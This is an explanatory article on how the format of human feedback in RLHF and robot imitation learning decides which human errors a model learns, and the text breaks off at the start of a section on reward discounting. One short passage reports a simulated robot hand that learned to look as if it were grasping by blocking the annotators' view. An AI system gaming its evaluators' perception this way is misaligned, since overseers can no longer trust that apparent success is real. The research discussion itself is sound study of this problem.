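# How the format of human feedback determines which human errors AI models learn

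## What people are asked for, and how errors enter the reward

Human feedback is information from people about how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train it. They use it when nobody can write a formula for success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot helping around a house and a car in city traffic. A helpful answer from a chatbot is just as hard to define.

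In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators judge samples of the system's behaviour. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score behaviour roughly as the annotators would. They then adjust the original system to earn high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure that was standard around the release of ChatGPT. Developers collected about 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people, built a reward model from comparisons on about 100,000 prompts, and then trained the system against that reward model on roughly 100,000 more prompts. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training. Much of the example text now comes from other models, and automatic checks can replace human judgement in mathematics and code. Human preferences remain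 central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

A reward model learns annotators' mistakes along with what they want, because its training data reflects both. The feedback format, meaning the kind of response developers ask people for, partly determines which mistakes the model learns.

### Five formats

In a demonstration, a person performs the task or writes the answer, so they have to produce something good themselves. In a comparison, the person sees two or more behaviours or answers and only has to choose which is better. In a rating, the person scores one behaviour or answer by itself, such as by giving it four stars, and has to use the scale consistently from one item to the next.

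The other two formats, critiques and edits, require more writing or more work. A critique describes what is right or wrong with an answer. The person has to notice a fault and then explain it. An edit turns the model's output into a better one. In robotics, an edit is a physical correction, in which someone takes hold of the moving arm and pushes it onto a better path. An editor must be able to fix a fault as well as spot it, and works from a draft they didn't produce.

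*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes feedback about what a system should do (demonstrations, corrections) from feedback about how well it is doing (comparisons, ratings). The two kinds can require different levels of skill. An expert may be able to give a near-perfect demonstration where a novice cannot, but the novice may still judge other people's attempts competently.

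Each format also has drawbacks, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Comparisons are easy to give but don't show precisely how much better the preferred option was. Scores carry more information, but they take more mental effort, are often poorly calibrated, and shift with the order in which people see the examples. Corrections take a lot of work and depend on the corrector's skill. Feedback in ordinary language can convey a lot at once, but people use words imprecisely and differently across cultures.

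Developers often collect feedback in several formats in one sitting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models chose the better of two answers, rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale from "marginally" to "significantly" better, and could then improve it by editing it directly or telling the model what to change.

### How each response becomes a training signal

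Demonstrations have the most direct route. The developer trains the model to make the demonstrated text more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{demo}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token after everything before it. *mR3* (2025) writes out this loss, averaged over a dataset, and it is the same one that developers use when they first train a language model on web text. Nothing in the formula measures whether the demonstration was any good. Every token in it counts as correct, including the ones where the writer got a fact wrong.

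For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error between the score a person gave, $v_i$, and the score the reward model predicts, $\hat r(y_i)$:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(v_i - \hat r(y_i)\big)^2.$$

If many people rate one answer, the prediction that minimises this loss is their average rating. Suppose each rating is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that all the raters share, and a random individual error. Over many ratings the random errors cancel, but the shared bias stays in the average, and the reward model learns it as part of the answer's quality.

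Comparisons need a bridge from "this one is better" to a number, and the standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Two answers with equal reward each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$ over all the pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

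The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If a generous annotator would have added half a point to every answer in a rating task, that error cancels out in a comparison because it applies equally to both answers. A preference for something that one answer has more of, such as length, still affects the comparison.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the same human error leads comparisons, but not ratings, to rank the worse of two behaviours first. Behaviour A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Behaviour B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth 0. B's average rating is therefore 4, which correctly places it above A's 1. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so comparisons place A above B.

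Edits, too, are usually turned into comparisons, with the edited version ranked above the draft. The Llama 3 team ranked edited responses above chosen ones, and chosen above rejected. An edit can also serve as a demonstration, with the model learning to write the edited text. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this first in *HelpSteer3*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but the model they trained often returned the draft unchanged. They suspect the token-by-token loss, since human editors leave most of the early words alone and a model that copies the draft gets nearly all of those right. Some early human edits were also poor. Editors were supposed to follow other annotators' written feedback, but many changed whatever they themselves thought needed changing. These edits shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, which the researchers attribute to deleting being easier than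 writing. They then paired unchanged drafts and poor edits with good edits and trained the model to tell them apart.

Critiques have no loss of their own. In HelpSteer3, annotators wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful an answer was, and the team trained one model to imitate those critiques and another to revise answers using them. For the first model, a critique is a demonstration of how to criticise. If no annotator mentions a fault, the first model gets no example of how to criticise it, and the second gets no example of how to fix it.

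These routes are conventions, and developers can swap them. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025) turned even demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstration as better than a stretch of random behaviour. All their feedback came from simulated people.

### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats feedback in all of these formats as a choice that the person made, often without thinking of it as one. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, could have left it running, so the learner can infer that standing still was better than what the robot was about to do.

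The description has three parts. There is a choice set $C$, the options the person could have picked. There is a mapping $\psi$, which the paper calls grounding, from each option to a behaviour of the robot, because a reward function scores behaviours and cannot score a sentence or a push. And there is the rationality coefficient $\beta$, which says how reliably the person picks the better option. The probability that a person picks option $c$ is

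$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

With two options and $\beta = 1$, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. If one of two options is a point better, the person chooses it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for an option that is good enough. The more reward the person is willing to forgo, the lower $\beta$ is. Only the choice set and the mapping change from format to format.

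| Feedback | What the person chooses from | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The behaviours on show | The one picked |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstration itself |
| Edit, as an improved version | The improved version and the original | The improved version |
| Edit, as a push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
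| Words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Approval or disapproval | The two responses | For approval, what the robot did; for disapproval, what the person had expected instead |

In the last row, Jeon and colleagues interpret approval and disapproval relative to what the person expected of the robot, rather than literally as +1 and −1, because experiments had found that people reward and punish this way.

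A learner that assumes the wrong choice set will draw the wrong conclusion. The risk is greatest for demonstrations, where nobody writes the options down. If a joystick cannot make sharp turns, a person using it will demonstrate wide turns, and a learner that assumes sharp turns were available will infer that the person prefers wide ones.

A second weakness is that $\beta$ accounts only for random errors. For any positive $\beta$, the better option is more likely to be chosen, and mistakes are more frequent when the options are close. The formula therefore can't represent a person who reliably prefers the worse option, and a learner given that person's choices changes its estimate of the reward until the worse option comes out better. Lindner and El-Assady make this criticism of the whole field: most methods assume that people are noisy but unbiased, which they call "of course, wrong". The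 same problem affects much of the simulated evidence. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated annotators' errors by adding random noise to the underlying rewards, and they acknowledge that this leaves out biases real people may have.

### Random and systematic error

A random error varies from one judgement to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time, though the sample was small, at 75 comparisons. If people have a stable preference and each judgement matches it independently with the same probability, 68% agreement corresponds to a probability of 80%. A single judgement would then be wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five about 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 0.1% of the time.

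Suppose instead that some feature of the worse answer appeals to everyone, so each person picks that answer with probability 60%. The majority vote of 25 annotators then favours the worse answer about 85% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more annotators are added. This is a systematic error, meaning an error in the same direction across judgements. More data gives a more precise estimate of the biased preference.

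Experiments with corrupted labels support the milder half of this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers flipped a share of preference labels at random and found that, up to a point, reward models stayed about as accurate as before, but their confidence drifted towards 50–50. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.843 with clean labels on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomised, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them.

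In the same paper, however, accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 when the researchers systematically shifted the labels for strength of preference, so a systematic error can be nearly harmless. This shift probably did little harm because it was unrelated to the content of the answers, which left the reward model little to learn from it. The damaging systematic errors are those tied to some feature of the answer, such as its length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general principle that the learned reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using.

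*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this to biases caused by annotators' state while they work. These biases push in a consistent direction, concentrate on certain prompts, and can be shared by people who work under the same conditions. The paper concludes that a reward model will probably learn them and that a larger dataset will not reliably help. That conclusion is inferred from other kinds of supervised learning, though it fits the arithmetic above.

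In one case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from annotators who watched two-dimensional images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. No annotator could see the difference, so ten times as many annotators looking at the same images would have made the same mistake.

Quality control tends to catch random error and miss systematic error. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five judgements per pair of answers, kept the three that were most alike, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rise is good evidence that the outliers are gone, but little evidence that the remaining judgements are right, because people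 who share a bias agree with one another.

A more ambitious remedy is to give the statistical model extra parameters for each annotator or each item, so that it can represent the lean and subtract it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* doubts that this can work in general, because inconsistent answers have several causes that need different treatment. It recommends inexpensive checks during collection, such as showing people some items twice. This reveals random error but not a lean that is present both times. Asking the same question in another format can help reveal that lean.

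### Choosing and pricing

Long before RLHF, psychologists asked people to evaluate the same options in two different ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

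Students often ranked the bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Of the 173 students, 127 later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, and 144 never did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these reversals. Their null model assumed that each person has one true preference but misreports it at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No version of this model fitted the data exactly, and the closest one implied that the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, whatever the error rates. In the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of responses. The pattern also appeared in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for real money after long instructions. Eleven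 of them made the predicted reversal at least some of the time. The experimenters interviewed 11 participants afterwards and pressed them to resolve the contradiction, but two refused to change any of their answers.

Their explanation is anchoring, where a judgement stays too close to a starting value. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount to win, since it is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards too little for the odds and the possible loss. This hardly affects prices for the safe bets, because the $4 prize is close to the right price, but the students priced the long shots at an average of $3.56 more than they were worth. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said his assessment of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

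The parallel with AI training is imperfect because a price is not a rating. In earlier work by the same researchers, ratings of attractiveness agreed with choices, but prices did not. The experiments therefore cannot be used to predict in which direction an annotator's ratings of chatbot answers will differ from their comparisons. They do show that a person can consistently rank the same options in two contradictory orders, depending on the question, and that random error cannot explain it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspected something similar of their annotators, who might give two answers a 3 out of 4 each and still prefer one.

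Anchoring applies to edits even more directly, because an editor starts from a draft.

### One person, two answers, five formats

In this invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle. Answer A is 100 words long and has a quality of 6 out of 10. It leaves out the final rinse. Answer B is 250 words long and has a quality of 5. It mentions the rinse but repeats itself and gives the wrong amount of vinegar.

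An annotator sees A and B side by side. The longer one looks more thorough, and each word adds 0.01 to a response's appeal, so A comes to 6 + 1.0 = 7.0 and B to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, B wins 62% of the time, whereas A would have won 73% of the time on quality alone. A more attentive annotator picks B even more often, 82% of the time at $\beta = 3$, because $\beta$ measures how closely people's choices follow the appeal they feel, and length has distorted that appeal. A reward model that learns this weight will score 100 extra words as highly as one extra point of quality.

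The same annotator now rates each answer alone. B's length is less striking without a short answer next to it, so each word adds only 0.003 to the score. A scores 6.3 and B scores 5.75. The bias still shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.55, but the order is right.

When asked for a demonstration, the annotator writes 80 words from memory, forgets the rinse, and produces an answer of quality 4. The model learns to imitate this answer, even though the annotator could have recognised A as better. When asked for a critique of B, the annotator writes that it is too long and repeats everything. This criticism is fair, but the comparison rewarded that length and repetition. The annotator does not mention the vinegar, because they do not know the right amount either.

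When asked to edit B, the annotator cuts the repetition and stops at 220 words, but leaves the wrong amount of vinegar. If the developer records that the edited version is better than the draft, both versions contain the wrong amount and its effect roughly cancels, so the reward model learns only that the repetition was bad. If the developer uses the edited text as a demonstration, the model is trained to imitate the mistake. If the draft had been A, the same person would have added a line about rinsing and finished at 110 words.

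## Demonstrations: robots and cars taught by people of uneven skill

In robotics, researchers can clearly measure the effects of poor human demonstrations because they can time every movement and count how often the trained robot succeeds. The usual training method, behaviour cloning, works much like imitating text token by token. A neural network called a policy receives what the robot senses at each moment and is trained to match the action the human operator took at that moment.

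### One expert and six operators of graded skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded people controlling simulated robot arms over the internet. The operators steered the arm with a smartphone and watched it on a video stream in a web browser, from tens to several thousand miles away. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. A second dataset has 50 demonstrations from each of six operators, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

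The table gives the results for a task called Square, in which the arm picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod. One kind of policy uses only current observations, while the other also uses up to half a second of earlier ones. Success is the share of test runs that the robot finished within 20 or 25 seconds, measured with the best version of the policy from each training run.

| Who demonstrated | Demonstrations | Average length | Success without memory | Success with memory |
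|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 200 | 8 s | 79% | 84% |
| All six operators | 300 | 13 s | 53% | 78% |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 9 s | 59% | 66% |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 13 s | 27% | 45% |
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 18 s | 22% | 39% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 14 s | 47% | 73% |

The operators completed the task in all of these recordings, so the policies were not copying failed attempts. Even so, the inexperienced pair's demonstrations produced much weaker policies than an equal number from the experienced pair. The task of moving a drinks can from one bin to another was easier, and there policies with memory did nearly as well when trained on the inexperienced pair's demonstrations (92% success) as on the experienced pair's (99%). Without memory, the success rates were 57% and 83%.

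Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of the policy without memory from 59% to 47%, but raised that of the policy with memory from 66% to 73%. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on what they have just done as well as what they currently see, and a policy without memory has no access to those earlier actions.

The researchers also tried telling the learner which demonstrations were bad. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator placed the can correctly once and threw it out of reach once. The policy with memory, which got no labels, succeeded 70% of the time. Three algorithms that received success and failure labels reached 75%, 45% and 6%. About 100 good demonstrations alone produced near-perfect results on this task, so deleting the bad half would have worked better than any of these 2021 algorithms.

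### What the policies inherited

Later experiments on the same recordings show which of the demonstrators' flaws carried over to the policies. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained new policies on the experienced and inexperienced pairs' demonstrations and let each test run continue for up to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations of Square, the inexperienced pair's policies succeeded in 35% of runs within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. The experienced pair's policies succeeded in 55% and 57%. Most of the gap on this task arose because the inexperienced pair's policies finished late, which the original time limit counted as failure.

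The inexperienced pair's policies had learned to be slow. In runs where the robot grasped the nut once and kept hold of it, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as the experienced pair's policies. The inexperienced operators had taken 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones. Other late successes came after the robot had lost its grip or had to grasp again. On the can task, the longer time limit closed only about a quarter of the gap, so something other than speed must account for most of it.

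Pauses explain little of why the inexperienced pair's Square recordings were longer than the experienced pair's. They were 1.93 times as long at first, and still 1.81 times as long after Guo and colleagues deleted every moment in which the robot's hand moved at less than two centimetres a second. The inexperienced operators must have moved the robot more slowly, or by longer routes, throughout the task.

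Pauses matter more in other settings. According to *MoMaGen* (2025), operators in simulation have trouble judging depth and often hold the gripper almost still before they touch an object. A policy that receives only the current observation cannot tell how long it has waited, so it may copy the pause and never move on. *MoMaGen* removes these pauses before training. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), policies tended to stall at the delicate points of a task where the experts' recordings contained small movements. Other teams try to prevent the problem during data collection. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) told operators to "Keep moving" and limited most tasks to 20 seconds.

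Operators can also use different strategies that fail when averaged. The simplest form of behaviour cloning minimises the squared error between the policy's action and the operator's, the same loss used for ratings. If half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their actions minimises this error but leads straight into the obstacle. The standard policy of Mandlekar and colleagues avoids this by assigning probabilities to several possible actions. When they restricted it to a single action, its success on the data from several operators dropped, by as much as 58% in relative terms on a task with two arms.

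Even with several alternatives available, mixing operators makes demonstrations less useful. Guo and colleagues found that, under the 25-second limit, a set recorded by the inexperienced pair had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced pair to give the same success rate on Square. Each inexperienced demonstration was therefore worth 0.65 of an experienced one. Demonstrations in a half-and-half set should then be worth 0.82 on average, and the set should need to be 1.22 times as large as an experienced one. It had to be 13% larger than that. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the mixed set gave a success rate of 47%, lower than the 52% from the inexperienced pair's demonstrations alone. The researchers think differences in pace may be responsible, because the same situation is then followed by a fast movement in some recordings and a slow one in others.

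Weaker recordings can still help. When Guo and colleagues added an equal number of inexperienced demonstrations to a set of experienced ones, success rose at all four sizes they tried. But such recordings may not be worth paying for, because inexperienced operators take longer over each demonstration. Building a dataset from their work alone is cheaper only if they earn less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly pay.

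### Whether a model can outplay its teachers

These robots mostly did worse than the people they copied, but a chess experiment shows that a learner can outperform its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue written records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against a chess engine.

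The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass its teachers.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At temperature 1, the network plays each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't beat the best teacher, provided that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. If $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of teacher $i$'s moves and $\bar f$ is the even mixture of all $k$ teachers, then

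$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Near temperature 0, the network almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This amounts to a majority vote among the teachers, which can produce better moves than any single teacher would.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 60% make mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, they might be spread over six bad moves, with 10% each. A network at temperature 1 plays the best move 40% of the time, while one near temperature 0 plays it every time. But if all 60% make the same mistake, that bad move is the most common one, and the network near temperature 0 plays it every time. Lowering the temperature removes the independent mistakes but raises the shared one from 60% of moves to 100%.

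The network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the engine's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time near temperature 0, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. Its estimated chance of winning also rose, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of that gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote were removing occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the third network failed because players rated 1500 do not play like players rated 2000 who make random mistakes, although players rated 1000 may play like 1500-rated players who do. In support, they found that moves varied less in the dataset that included stronger players. They could check only positions that occur in many games, mainly openings and endings, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

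*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, yet a model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a vote fails when they do. A model can still outperform each expert if people write mostly about what they know, because correct answers then outnumber errors in the training text.

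The slowness in the robot data is more like a shared misconception than a blunder. If both inexperienced operators move slowly, taking a vote between their demonstrations won't make the robot fast.

### Removing demonstrations before training

Since averaging leaves such flaws in place, several teams have tried to find and delete the demonstrations that cause harm.

The simplest method uses only the movement. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) break the path of the robot's hand into its component frequencies and add up the power at all of them. They then discard the demonstrations with the highest totals, aiming to remove jerky, oscillating movements. They tested the filter on recordings from 15 lay users, whose demonstrations were long and full of trial and error. For policies given the exact positions of the objects,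 discarding half the demonstrations raised success from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on Square. Policies using camera images improved less, from 5% to 21% and from 21% to 34%, respectively.

They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt a general-purpose policy. When trained on all of a person's demonstrations, the robot opened the microwave in 15% of attempts on average. After the researchers removed 40% of each person's demonstrations, it succeeded in 38%. The success rate rose for all five people, though for two of them it rose by only five percentage points, or one extra success in 20 attempts.

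It is less clear that the filter removes jerkiness. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result in signal processing, a signal's total power across all frequencies depends only on its size at each moment and the number of moments. Under the formula as written in the paper, a slow, smooth demonstration can therefore score as badly as a short, jerky one. Part of the filter's success may come from discarding slow attempts, which would fit what Guo and colleagues found.

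A smooth demonstration can also be a bad one to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for a person but tends to make the spoon slip when a robot tries it. The researchers first train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task. They then train a small classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and discard the demonstrations that look like the failures. In one task this mostly removed demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above, and in another those that gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. Across four tasks on a real robot, the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from 0% to 20%.

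*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's later successes and failures. In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest lifted it first. The policy learned only to slide. When the researchers shifted the weight in the bin so that sliding became unreliable, the policy failed every time. Curating the demonstrations with their method raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. Another filter, designed to keep consistent demonstrations, kept too many of the sliding ones because lifting varied more from one recording to the next.

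Agia and colleagues also found that the demonstrations people had labelled as best did not always produce the best policies. On Square, removing almost any demonstration from the six-operator dataset made their policy worse. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. Sojib and colleagues used a newer type of policy than those of 2021 and got a different result on Square, where discarding half the demonstrations raised success from 87% to 90%. In their tests, filtering with *CUPID* lowered average success from 58% to 53%. Filtering produces large gains when the recordings are very uneven or include strategies that robots can't reproduce reliably, but there is no good evidence yet that any one filter works across tasks.

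### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Even a skilled demonstration may not show what the person wants, and better operators and better filters would not fix that. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this possibility in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route through traffic for 15 to 20 minutes and was told to drive as they normally would.

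In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. Nobody told them one of the styles was theirs. In pilot tests, people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator such as its stiff brakes, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, and smoothed out wobbles in the steering. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

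The researchers compared the styles using a defensiveness score calculated from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test drives. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test treated ratings from different drives as independent even though they came from the same 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference was clear on only two of the four drives, and on another the students on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

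Most of the students believed they were choosing their own driving style. On each drive, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated less with that of their actual driving (0.40). One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

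A policy trained on these students' driving would learn to follow the car ahead as closely as they did, which for many of them was closer than they liked as passengers. This error is systematic, so recording more of their driving would not remove it. Filtering out clumsy demonstrations would not remove it either, because following closely is not clumsy driving. Asking the students to demonstrate the style they want may not help, since many could not recognise their own style. The researchers learned of the preference only because they also asked for ratings.

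The sample was small and mostly aged 18 to 24, the simulator did not move, and the students could choose only among four styles, so the study cannot show how they would ideally like to be driven. In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants also misidentified their own driving and generally rated it significantly lower than a passive style.

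## Live scores: how people reward an agent while it learns

The driving study used ratings to check what people wanted, but other research uses them to train the agent directly. People watch a simulated agent or a robot act and press a button or move a slider to reward or punish it, and the agent adjusts its behaviour as the scores come in. Researchers usually call these annotators trainers. Trainers do not need to be able to do the task, but they have to judge the agent's behaviour moment by moment, often within a second.

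### Encouragement and hints

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) was one of the first studies of how people use such scores. It asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 possible situations, each with two to seven available actions. Participants could teach Sophie only by using the mouse to send a score between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time while the game ran.

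All but one of them succeeded, but they did not use the scores as the learning algorithm assumed. On average, 69.8% of a participant's scores were positive. The researchers first suspected that this was because Sophie improved, but most participants already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, put the number at 16 of the 18, citing a longer 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal. Of the 46 people they looked at who had trained agents in two other games, 45 gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose agents played Tetris very badly.

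Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. People may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they expected praise to work better. They may also have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. This kind of algorithm rarely changes its behaviour straight after a score.

Participants also used scores as hints. They could click on an object to show what a score was about, and the instructions described these scores as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on and treated every score as feedback on what had just happened. A hint to pick up the bowl could therefore reinforce turning towards the shelf.

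*How people talk when teaching a robot* (2008), a study of spoken teaching, found a similar mixture. People gave direction before an action, guidance as the learner signaled what it was about to do, and feedback afterwards. A single number cannot show which of these the trainer meant. In the kitchen game, this mostly slowed training. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that people's strategies greatly affected how long training took, and that agents designed to use guidance learned faster.

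### TAMER: predicting the trainer's next score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed a method specifically for human scores. They called it TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The agent builds a small reward model of its trainer during the session and always takes the action that it expects the trainer to score highest. At each time step, it does the following:

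1. It adds up any scores that have arrived since the last step. If there are none, it skips to step 3, because a silent trainer may not be paying attention.
2. It compares the trainer's score $h$ with the score $\hat H(s,a)$ that the model predicted for the last action $a$ in situation $s$, and corrects the model's weights $w$ in proportion to the error.
3. It observes the new situation and predicts a score for each available action.
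4. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

In the simplest version, the correction in step 2 is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\, f(s,a),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8 and the next prediction for that action will be higher. Each correction is a small step towards minimising the squared error, the usual loss for ratings, so a lean in the trainer's scores becomes part of the model.

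Live scores also arrive late. Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. The delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second. In their other task, mountain car, the agent has to rock a simulated car back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. It chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so TAMER spread each score over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the key press.

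Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained agents for the mountain car task, without being told how the agents learned. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. The four other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison table cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, though the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. A discarded version of one program had reached about 42 lines by its third game but then got worse. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

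### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

TAMER considers only the next score. Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of future rewards, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

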